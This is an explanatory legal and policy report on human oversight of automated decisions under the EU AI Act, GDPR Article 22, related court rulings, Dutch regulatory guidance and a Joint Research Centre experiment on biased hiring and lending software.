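People seem to trust automated decisions more when a person is involved. *In AI We Trust?* (2019) compared how people judged decisions made by a human or by AI, using models trained by either human data scientists or automated methods. Participants trusted AI decisions more if people had trained the model, but the training method made no difference to their trust in human decisions. The study concluded that trust increases only if a human is involved, either during training or when the decision is made.

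Participants were sceptical of automated training even though, as the study noted, it can produce models at least as good as those built by people. Their trust therefore depended partly on who took part, whether or not that person improved the result. Some assumed that data scientists knew what they were doing. Others were warier, and one pointed out that without any information, they could not judge whether the scientists had trained the AI to be unfair. The study did not test how much trust a worthless review would create, such as one by a reviewer who approves everything.

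A claimant who reads that "a member of staff has reviewed your application" cannot tell a careful review from one that took ten seconds. If the sentence reassures her either way, she may not appeal against a wrong refusal, and the office has less reason to pay for careful reviews.

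## What does the AI Act require, and of whom?

The AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee (Article 14) and deployers to assign suitable people to oversee them (Article 26). For the benefits office and its supplier, these duties start in December 2027 at the earliest.

### What the supplier must build

Article 14(1) of the amended Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires providers to design a system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it for as long as it is in use. If a clerk's screen shows only the word "refuse" and a button to confirm it, the provider has probably breached this duty, however accurate the software is, because the clerk has nothing to check the recommendation against.

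Under paragraph 2, oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. For example, a provider that sells software to advise clerks can easily foresee that a busy office will treat the advice as the decision. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, find it interesting that the paragraph does not mention human autonomy, because the expert group's ethics guidelines and the White Paper had both linked oversight to it. Under the final wording, the provider must help people reduce risks but has no separate duty to preserve their autonomy.

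Under paragraph 3, the provider can build measures into the system where this is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. To deal with applicants who share a name, the supplier could program the software to pass their files to a clerk without a recommendation, or write in the instructions that clerks must compare dates of birth before confirming any refusal. The instruction costs the supplier almost nothing but gives the clerk another task on every file. The requirement that measures fit the risks should stop a supplier from leaving everything to the clerk, but the Act sets no minimum for what the supplier must build in.

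For AI in products, Article 14 may apply only partly, or not directly at all. The Digital Omnibus allows the Commission to limit certain duties, including those in Article 14, where product law already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases, which could include medical devices. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so a hospital would still have to assign competent overseers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that most of the Act does not apply directly to a separate group of products that includes cars. Legislators plan to write corresponding requirements into the laws on those products. Article 14 therefore does not directly cover either of the White Paper's driverless car examples.

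### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14(4) of the AI Act lists five things that providers must enable human overseers to do. It binds only providers, but overseers would gain little from most of these provisions unless the organisation using the system also supported them.

| The clerk must be able to | What the supplier can do | What the office can add |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Disclose known weaknesses, such as confusing people with the same name | Give the clerk time to study them, and access to refusal rates |
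| Remain aware of automation bias | Warn about it on the screen and in the instructions | Keep the caseload low enough for real checks |
| Interpret the output correctly | Explain what a score measures and show the records behind it | Train the clerk with real files |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Let the clerk grant a claim against the recommendation | Allow this without a manager's consent |
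| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Build a stop function that keeps pending claims intact | Decide who may use it and who handles claims in the meantime |

The supplier must enable all this "as appropriate and proportionate". In In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at the Polish firm Wardyński & Partners, takes "proportionate" to concern how intensive the oversight should be, so a system that poses small risks might need checks only at intervals. He takes "appropriate" to concern how well a measure fits the particular system, and warns against using the word as an excuse to leave a measure out. He accepts that some systems will have to work more slowly so that people can follow them. Other software may help the clerk, for example by pointing out unusual files, but it cannot replace the clerk's understanding of what the system is doing.

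### Two people for biometric identification

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If a football club lawfully used such a system to spot banned supporters, its stewards could not turn anyone away before both checks. The rule would not apply to a benefits office that compared a claimant's face with the photo on her identity card, because that only verifies that she is who she claims to be.

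Recital 73 makes the rule easier to follow. One of the two people may be the person operating the system, and it can be enough for the logs to record both verifications. The log entries would be the same whether each person checked the result carefully or just clicked to confirm it.

Police, border, migration and asylum authorities are exempt where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. These authorities are among the most likely users of the technology, so national legislators could remove much of the rule's effect. Article 26 would still forbid police decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on systems that identify people after the event, and Article 5 contains a similar ban for live identification in public places.

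### What the benefits office must do

Article 26 requires the office to follow the supplier's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not define these terms. For the clerk, competence presumably includes knowing the rules on housing assistance as well as the software's weaknesses, and authority must include the power to grant a claim that the software would refuse. Time is not listed, but a clerk with three minutes per file could argue that this is a lack of support. The office could reply that Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own resources. The clerk has the better argument, because that freedom exists for the purpose of carrying out the oversight measures.

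The office must monitor the software and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, as the European Commission's summary of the article also notes. If the office has reason to think the software may endanger people's rights even when clerks follow the instructions, it must stop using the software and inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems on the market. Repeated refusals caused by mistaken identity could be such a reason. A bank has an easier task because it fulfils the monitoring duty by complying with the financial rules on internal governance.

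If the office controls the data that goes into the software, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. This duty partly answers the IIEA's question about who is responsible for bad data. It does not settle the case of the namesake, because income records can be relevant to a claim and still belong to the wrong person.

The Omnibus softened the AI literacy duty in Article 4 less than it may appear, because deployers previously had to ensure sufficient literacy only "to their best extent", as Osborne Clarke's comparison shows. The European Union justified the change in a recital, arguing that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European AI Board must recommend common objectives.

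Article 26 is worded more strictly than Article 4. A short course that teaches the clerk nothing might satisfy Article 4, but the clerk would still lack the competence that Article 26 requires. Once the high-risk duties apply, the office would have to provide better training or assign somebody else.

### Oversight in the fundamental rights impact assessment

Before first using the software, the office must also assess how the software could affect people's fundamental rights. Article 27 imposes this duty on public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The assessment must describe how the office will carry out the oversight measures in the supplier's instructions, the risks to the people affected, and what the office will do if those risks materialise, including how people can complain.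 The office then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, but does not need its approval.

A useful description would state how many files each clerk reviews in a day, what the clerk can see, and whether a manager can block an override. Article 27 does not require this much detail. It also does not require proof that clerks can recognise a wrong recommendation, which Kak and colleagues had wanted. The office only has to describe its arrangements, even if they are poor.

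The Omnibus also reduced the paperwork. If the office's data protection impact assessment under the GDPR already covers a point, the office may now refer to that assessment or copy in the relevant parts. The Commission's AI Office must develop a questionnaire for deployers to fill in. The European Commission's notice *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invited comments on a draft. The final questions will affect what offices write about oversight. If the template has only a box for "oversight measures", many offices will probably copy the supplier's instructions into it.

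### Does a person have to review every decision?

The clerk must be able to override the software, but in most cases neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to look at each file before the letter goes out. Besides biometric identification, Wojdyło finds such a duty only for software that assesses whether someone is likely to commit a crime. The Act bans such assessments if they rely solely on profiling, but allows software that supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts.

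Read literally, the Act leaves it doubtful whether the office has to exercise human oversight at all. Article 26 determines who should carry it out but does not plainly require deployers to ensure it. An office could argue that it complied by appointing a competent clerk, even if it never asked the clerk to do anything. Wojdyło considers this gap an essential defect of the Act but rejects the office's conclusion. The supplier's instructions must set out the oversight measures, and the office must follow those instructions. Article 27 also requires certain deployers to describe how they carry out oversight, which would make little sense if oversight were voluntary. Wojdyło's reading fits the Act's purpose much better, but it relies heavily on the instructions, and a careless supplier might leave oversight out of them.

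According to Wojdyło, the clerk must follow individual claims more closely when the outcome cannot be undone. Suppose software monitors several thousand students during an exam and removes anyone it flags for suspected cheating. A removed student loses the chance to take that exam, so a person must examine each case first. If an organisation can reverse its decisions, reviewing only those that people challenge may be enough. Wojdyło also recommends periodically testing a sample of the results, whether or not anyone has challenged them.

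A refusal of housing assistance falls between these cases. The office can pay the money later, but it cannot undo an eviction that happens in the meantime. Wojdyło's reasoning so supports checking refusals in advance, at least for applicants who are close to losing their homes. The supplier could argue that the refusal itself is reversible and specify only a review after complaints.

All four forms of oversight from the White Paper remain available, but the Act gives them different weight. Live monitoring is the best preserved, because overseers must be able to monitor and stop a system, and deployers must monitor its operation. Providers can build in limits at the design stage as one kind of oversight measure, and Recital 73 says that systems should, "where appropriate", have constraints they cannot override. For review afterwards, the clerk must be able to reverse an output, but Article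 14 gives the claimant no right to request a review. Validating outputs beforehand became optional, except for remote biometric identification. The Commission's original example, that only a person may refuse an application for social security benefits, did not become a rule.

### What "effectively" demands

If the clerk reviews a file, the supplier and the office still need to know how good that review has to be. That depends largely on the word "effectively" in Article 14, which Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden, analyses in a 2026 commentary on the Act. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, Fink organises the requirements around three markers: the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. At the benefits office, the clerk would need the power to grant the claim, an understanding of how the software matches applicants to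 income records, and working conditions that allow a proper check. Poland's employment advisers had the authority but lacked those working conditions.

The Act is much more specific about authority and comprehension than about the working environment. Article 14(4) covers overriding and understanding the system in some detail, while working conditions come in mainly through the word "support" in Article 26. Corrêa and colleagues criticise the Act on similar grounds, arguing that it lacks provisions on organisation-level oversight and on how long oversight should last.

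In a podcast that Leiden University summarises, Fink also argues that people are not great at double-checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output, but can give those affected the hearing to which they are entitled. The clerk might therefore achieve more by phoning the applicant than by checking the software's score. None of the five capabilities in Article 14 involves contact with the person affected, but an office could add such a call to its own procedure. Fink warns against using the presence of a person in the loop as a reason to cut back other safeguards.

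In the title of a 2023 article on human oversight in the draft Act, the legal scholar Lena Enqvist asked "what, when and by whom?" The final text is clearest on "by whom", since deployers must assign oversight to people with the right qualifications. On timing, it requires only that oversight be possible while the system is in use. Whether the overseer should examine single files, overall refusal rates or both depends largely on the supplier's instructions.

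The European Commission's drafts of May 2026 cover which systems count as high-risk, not these duties. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) announce separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the obligations of providers and deployers. The classification guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A supplier designing benefits software for 2027 therefore has to decide for itself what effective oversight means.

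### The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias

Awareness of automation bias is the capability that has drawn the most detailed criticism. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. The mention was already in the Commission's 2021 draft, and they found little in the legislative history to explain why legislators named only this bias and not, for example, algorithm aversion. Perhaps legislators worry more about people who wrongly follow a machine's advice than about people who wrongly reject it.

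Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that the duty falls on the provider, although the bias arises at the deployer. Psychological research links automation bias to factors including tiredness, workload, training, accountability for results and the social environment. The supplier of the benefits software controls the interface and the instructions, but it cannot reduce the clerk's workload. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that "competence, training and authority" in Article 26 should be read together with Article 14, which would require the benefits office to raise awareness too where it controls the causes. They call this reading plausible, which seems fair. If courts accept it, duties will be divided less unevenly than they appear to be in the text.

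They also fear that providers will treat the duty as a simple notice requirement. The supplier could add a sentence to its manual warning clerks not to rely too much on the software, and do nothing more. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this approach because Article 14 requires effective oversight, so somebody has to assess whether the warning worked. The supplier might also warn too often. If the software marked every recommendation as doubtful, the clerk might start rejecting correct ones, and the supplier would not bear the consequences of those mistakes.

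Enforcement would be difficult even if everyone agreed on who was responsible. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong refusal cannot show that the clerk trusted the software too much, because the clerk may have misread the file or misunderstood the law. An investigator usually needs many decisions to demonstrate a bias, and recreating the clerk's working conditions in an experiment would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier consider expert testimony the most practical option. A psychologist could examine what the supplier told the clerk and check the time stamps for signs of inattention, such as two hundred refusals confirmed at ten-second intervals.

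An investigator would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate this with recruitment software whose provider considers a selection fair if each group's success rate is at least 80% of the most successful group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software selects four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's test, but an overseer might reasonably find it fair because the numbers are so small. EU discrimination law may not settle the matter, since it relies more on context than on a fixed percentage. If the overseer accepts the list, nobody can easily tell whether automation bias was the reason. This problem is smaller for factual errors, since an investigator can establish that the income records belonged to a namesake.

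Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI, cover all relevant biases, and bind deployers as well as providers. The requirements could then change as the evidence improves, but this would not help where Article 14 does not apply. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, including certain tools that look for unusual patterns in decisions people have already made.

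Suppose the clerk decided each claim first, and the software then flagged decisions that differed from the office's usual practice. Unless the software profiled individuals, the provider could conclude that it was not high-risk, and no authority would review that conclusion beforehand. A tired clerk might still change every flagged decision without reopening the file. Laux and Ruschemeier want providers to check the safeguards against automation bias before they claim this exemption.

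## When does human review of an automated decision count as real?

Until the AI Act's high-risk duties begin, the housing applicant's main protection against an automated refusal is Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule on solely automated decisions. Article 22 would clearly apply if the benefits office's software sent refusals by itself. It is unclear whether it applies when a clerk confirms each refusal first, because the GDPR does not define how much human involvement is enough to stop a decision being solely automated.

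### What Article 22 forbids and allows

Article 22 is worded as a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, but the EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), reads it as a prohibition in principle that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The office could therefore break the law by automating its refusals even if no claimant objected.

Three exceptions allow an organisation to automate a decision: when this is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health or religion. A bank might rely on a contract or on consent. The benefits office would normally need a law, since it has no contract with the claimant and she is hardly free to refuse consent if she needs the money for rent.

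An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 22(3) does not mention decisions authorised by law, but the CJEU held that a law authorising them must provide at least the same rights. So even if national law let the office automate refusals, the woman could still ask for a person to review hers. That review would come after the refusal and at her request, whereas the clerk's check comes before the letter goes out and determines whether the refusal is a solely automated decision at all.

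### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

An organisation that cannot use any of the exceptions can still comply by putting a person into the process. The EU's data protection authorities, in their guidelines on Article 22, adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018, allow an organisation to keep using profiles of people if it significantly increases human intervention, so that the process is no longer fully automated. PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on data protection in research, quotes the passage.

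This is sensible advice if the reviewer does real work. But careful reviews are expensive, and the office gets the legal benefit as soon as its decisions stop being "solely" automated, so it has a reason to choose the cheapest review that will qualify. It could then avoid the prohibition and also the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, which depend on Article 22. On one reading, the right to an explanation depends on it too. If a clerk clicks through two hundred files in a morning without reviewing any of the claims, two hundred people could lose all these protections.

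The guidelines quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), require oversight to be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer should have authority and competence, and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record in its data protection impact assessment how far people are involved, and at what stage. If someone routinely applies the software's results without actually influencing the outcome, the decision remains solely automated.

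"Actual influence" is hard to judge from the decisions alone. Suppose the software is right about all fifty of today's claims, and a clerk checks each file carefully before agreeing. The clerk has changed nothing, but the review was real because the clerk would have corrected a wrong recommendation. Another clerk who confirmed all fifty recommendations without reading the files would have produced identical letters. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs to know what each clerk would have done if the software had been wrong.

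### A "symbolic act" at Uber

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether a company's human review was real. London drivers, supported by their union, had sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola in three linked cases. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one of the rulings, reports that nobody spoke to these drivers or heard their side, and that they lost significant income.

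The drivers wanted information about the algorithms. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but the court limited this right to decisions covered by Article 22. The drivers could therefore get information about their deactivations only if no person had meaningfully taken part in those decisions. Uber argued that members of its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after the software flagged possible fraud.

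The court found that Uber had not shown this work to be much more than a purely symbolic act. The court had seen no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. The ruling overturned the lower court's finding on human involvement, according to Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers.

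Uber's case suffered because the company lacked evidence that anyone had considered the drivers individually. The benefits office would have the same difficulty if its only record of a review were a time stamp and the clerk's initials. Notes on which records the clerk compared, or on a call to the applicant, would be much better evidence, though the ruling does not mean that every review must include a phone call.

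According to WageIndicator, the case against Ola concerned a fraud probability score, an "earning profile" and the allocation of rides. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on all three rulings, reports that the court granted most of the requests but rejected one driver's. The companies had to disclose the factors in their decisions and the weight of each at an aggregate level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. The court accepted that trade secrets might justify withholding some details, but not everything. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not followed the order in two drivers' cases. The drivers' union ADCU put the resulting penalties at €584,000 in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*.

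Metikoš calls the rulings a partial victory but criticises the court's narrow reading of Article 15. The English text grants information about automated decision-making "at least in those cases" covered by Article 22, which could mean that other cases qualify too. In 2020 the Austrian data protection authority granted a request for such information even though the decision was not fully automated. Metikoš prefers this approach because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. The narrow reading also gives companies more reason to add nominal human review, since they owe less of an explanation when a decision falls outside Article 22.

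In a 2026 collective claim, the foundation WIE International argues that Uber breaches Article 22 because its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention.

### When a score is the decision

A reviewer at one company may have little to decide if another company's software has already determined the outcome. SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay a loan, and supplies them to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

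The data protection authority in the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22. In December 2023 the CJEU held in case C-634/21 that calculating the score is such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

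The CJEU reasoned that the score met all three conditions of Article 22. The term "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation. The calculation was automated profiling. The score also affected OQ significantly because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The CJEU also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates scores. The ruling closes this gap, so SCHUFA needs one of the three exceptions. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided one, which that court seriously doubted.

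After this ruling, a company can no longer rely merely on having a person sign the final refusal. How far the ruling applies within a single organisation is less certain. The CJEU's argument about the gap concerned three parties, whereas the benefits office runs the software itself and is responsible for the whole procedure. Still, the CJEU's broad definition of a decision does not depend on the number of parties. If clerks turn down nearly everyone the software recommends refusing, the claimant has a good argument that the recommendation is the decision.

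The CJEU set no percentage for "strongly". A high rate of agreement between clerks and software cannot be sufficient by itself, because an office with accurate software and diligent clerks would then do worse under the test than one with poor software. It makes more sense to ask whether the clerks agree because of the recommendation or because they reached the same conclusion from the file.

### What an explanation must contain

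*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) concerned a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused a customer the contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. Her credit score was in fact good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court ruled that the agency had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling then asked the CJEU what the agency had to do in practice.

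The CJEU press release *Automated credit assessment* (February 2025) states that the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. If the organisation believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. National law may not impose a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

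The CJEU's reason was that people need to understand a decision to challenge it. Suppose the housing applicant learns that the software used a monthly income of €3,400 and would have recommended a grant at €1,500. She can see at once that the income figure is wrong. She probably could not have found that error from a formula with forty variables.

The Dutch data protection authority has since drafted guidance on such explanations. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance on right to explanation* reports that organisations would have to publish a general explanation, usually in a privacy statement, and on request give a personal one that connects the individual's data to the outcome.

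### The Dutch guidance on meaningful review

None of these rulings describes how to organise a good review. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, addressed that question in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from March. The final version followed on 23 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. It keeps the draft's four themes of people, technology, process and governance. The authority offers the document as practical help, and in the draft it warns against using the many questions as a checklist, because not all of them suit every process.

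The draft's most useful idea is that a reviewer can add information and judgement that the software lacks. Software might flag a very large payment as fraud when someone has misplaced a comma, or treat a blank address field as suspicious when the person's address is protected. A reviewer can recognise the innocent explanation only with access to other information and permission to use it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers that the decision may still be solely automated if the reviewer has no room for such judgements.

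Formal authority to override a system may also have little effect in practice. In one of the draft's examples, a manager sees that an alert about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but has never learned how to correct the system. At the Polish employment service, advisers rarely overrode the software. A handbook for advisers stated that the system recorded every change, and one adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

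The draft sets no minimum time for a review, because the time needed depends on the decision, but it warns against daily quotas. It also warns that the way a case is displayed can influence the reviewer before the review begins. A red risk score suggests guilt, and a reviewer who first sees the words "potential fraudster" may interpret the rest of the file accordingly. The employer's interests can also influence reviewers, for example if an insurance intermediary tells them not to favour policyholders too often.

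On competence, the draft cites an Austrian ruling that organisations must train and instruct reviewers not to accept an algorithm's results uncritically. Several people can share the review if one person cannot know both the subject and the software well enough. The authority does not assume that more human judgement is always better, since reviewers have their own prejudices and asking a claimant for more information can burden her.

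The guidance leaves some of the hardest legal questions open. In its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that the guidance does not settle when an outcome is a "decision" or when it affects someone significantly. The authority does use the guidance in supervision, however, and cites it in a letter asking the Dutch tax office for a plan on its automated selection of people for checks. In earlier advice (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024), it had taken the view that officials may use such selection without a specific law if they examine the risk of discrimination beforehand and at regular intervals, and a person then meaningfully assesses each case.

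### Would the clerk's review count?

The guidelines, rulings and Dutch guidance suggest seven tests. Those based on the Dutch guidance are good practice, and a court might give them less weight.

| Test | Basis | What the benefits clerk would need |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | EU guidelines | Power to grant a claim against the recommendation, without fear of punishment |
| Competence | EU guidelines, Austrian ruling | Knowledge of the housing rules and of how the software matches people to records |
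| All relevant data | EU guidelines | The application and income records, and a way to ask the applicant |
| Independent judgement | CJEU in the SCHUFA case | Reasons for refusing that come from the file as well as the software |
| Enough time | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | A caseload that allows the clerk to compare the records |
| A neutral presentation | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | A screen that does not label the applicant before the clerk has read the file |
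| Evidence | Amsterdam ruling on Uber | Records showing that the clerk considered individual cases |

Suppose the clerk is allowed to grant any claim, has taken a good course on the software and can open the income records. But the clerk has only three minutes per file and has confirmed 198 of the last 200 recommended refusals. The clerk meets the requirement for authority and probably the one for competence. The clerk probably fails the requirements for time and relevant data, because access to the records is of little use without time to read them.

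The 198 confirmations are suspicious, but they do not prove that the software is making the decisions. To find out more, the office could use a method from the Dutch draft and have the clerk decide some files before seeing the recommendation. If the clerk refuses nearly the same claims alone, the software is probably not making the decisions. If the clerk alone grants thirty claims that the software would refuse, but confirms such refusals after seeing the recommendation, the software probably is making them.

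Neither the guidelines nor the rulings specify how many tests a reviewer must pass. A reviewer who cannot change the result should fail on that ground alone, since the review has no useful effect. A badly designed screen might be excusable if the clerk has plenty of time and regularly finds mistakes. On the facts above, a court could well treat the refusals as solely automated. They would then be unlawful unless a national law authorised them, and even then each claimant would have a right to the human review that the clerk never carried out.

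### An explanation even when a person decides

If the clerk's review is real, the claimant loses the protection of Article 22 and, on the Amsterdam court's reading, the right to an explanation under Article 15. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. It can give her a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

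Metikoš complained in 2023 that the Commission's draft of the AI Act contained no such right, and legislators added one before adopting the Act. The right applies even when the decision was not solely automated, so the office cannot avoid it by having a clerk confirm the refusal. However, Article 86 gives no right to a new decision or to a review by a person. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and EU or national law may restrict it. Because it concerns high-risk systems, the housing applicant probably cannot rely on it before December 2027.

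### Stronger rights for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further for people who find work through apps such as Uber's. Article 10 requires platforms to monitor how automated decisions affect workers and to evaluate this at least every two years, together with workers' representatives. Platforms must employ enough people for this oversight, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. The Directive also protects these employees from dismissal or other penalties for overriding decisions, and a similar rule would have helped the Polish employment advisers.

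Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Under Article 11, workers can also demand an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and discuss it with a contact person at the platform. For serious decisions, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If a worker asks for a review, the platform must send a reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

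These rights avoid most of the argument over the word "solely", because they also cover decisions that software only supports. A platform could still ask an employee to approve suspensions without reading them, but it would have to write down its reasons and defend them if the driver objected. The London drivers would not benefit, because the Directive covers only work performed in the EU.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. If a state has missed that deadline, a driver there generally cannot rely on the Directive itself in a case against a private company, and has to rely on the GDPR and existing national rules until the state passes its law.

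### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, as part of a wider package of digital legislation, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22. The article currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and the new text would state when organisations may take them. Such decisions would still have to be necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on consent. But an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it.

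This last change matters most to lenders. A bank can nearly always employ someone to assess a loan application, so on a strict reading of "necessary" it can rarely use the contract exception. The new wording would give it more certainty. It might also give banks less reason to pay for nominal review, in which someone just clicks "confirm", because they could lawfully automate the decision. They would still owe a rejected customer human intervention and an explanation.

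The argument against the change is that it would leave the word "necessary" with little meaning. Automation could become the normal way to decide on loans and other contracts, with a person involved only if the customer asks. Many people will not ask, because they do not know they can or assume the computer was right. Replacing a right with a list of permitted uses could also weaken the claimant's position in borderline cases. However, the CJEU already treats Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions, so the new structure may change less than it appears to.

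The Digital Omnibus on AI left Article 22 unchanged. The rewording is in a separate proposal, which cannot take effect unless Parliament and the Council agree to it. The rewording would make little difference to the housing applicant, because a benefits office does not decide claims under a contract. The office would still need either a law that authorises automated refusals or a clerk who really reviews them.

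## Do human overseers catch the system's mistakes?

A clerk with the authority, training and time for a real review may still miss a wrong recommendation, and how often this happens varies widely by task. When AI gave doctors wrong advice in two medical experiments, inexperienced radiologists still reached the right answer in about a fifth of cases, while clinicians reading knee scans did so in about two thirds. The evidence from public authorities is thinner because they tend to count how often officials change an output rather than how often they should have.

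### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The experiment closest to the AI Act's oversight rules comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would correct software that discriminated by gender or nationality. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking workers in Italy and Germany.

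The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they could measure. In February 2023, 528 members of the public spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, a task that stood in for doing a job. They also played a game that simulated a bank loan. Each person received 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30. An investment turned this into 300 units, and the person then decided how much to pay back. On average, participants solved 61 sums and paid back 108 units.

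Next, the researchers trained software to predict which applicants would score in the top 30%. The "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score, which came from a questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" version also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. About 91% of its predictions were correct in hiring and 92% in lending, compared with 84.5% for the fair version in both. These figures may be too high, because the researchers did not set aside any data for a separate test.

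In the summer of 2023, each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair software and 477 had advice from the generic software. The advice included an overall grade for each applicant and marks showing how much each characteristic had counted for or against them. The researchers told users which software they had, and warned those with the generic version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well, so they had a reason to take good advice.

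The professionals mostly disregarded the software's advice. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, not much better than chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. They followed the fair software no more often than the generic software.

The advice still changed the pattern of their choices.

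| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Professionals favoured women | They favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | The bias against men disappeared | The bias remained |
| Generic AI | Professionals favoured men | They discriminated against Italians |

Professionals who knew that their software took gender into account therefore discriminated against women, although similar professionals working alone had tended to prefer women. This is compatible with the low figure of 55%. The group with generic advice made about 5,700 choices, so even a weak influence on each choice will show up in the total if the advice usually pushes in the same direction.

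Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias, and that they overrode the fair software to suit their own preferences. Their figures support the first claim well, but the second is less certain, because people's stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with the fair software as with the generic software or no software. The fair software neither strengthened nor removed the effect of people's own biases.

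Thirteen of the professionals later volunteered for interviews and small workshops. They distinguished their own biases from those of their employer and of society. But they saw their role as representing the employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They thought they could judge individual circumstances better than software, and they doubted that software could rate an interview. They complained that they never found out whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

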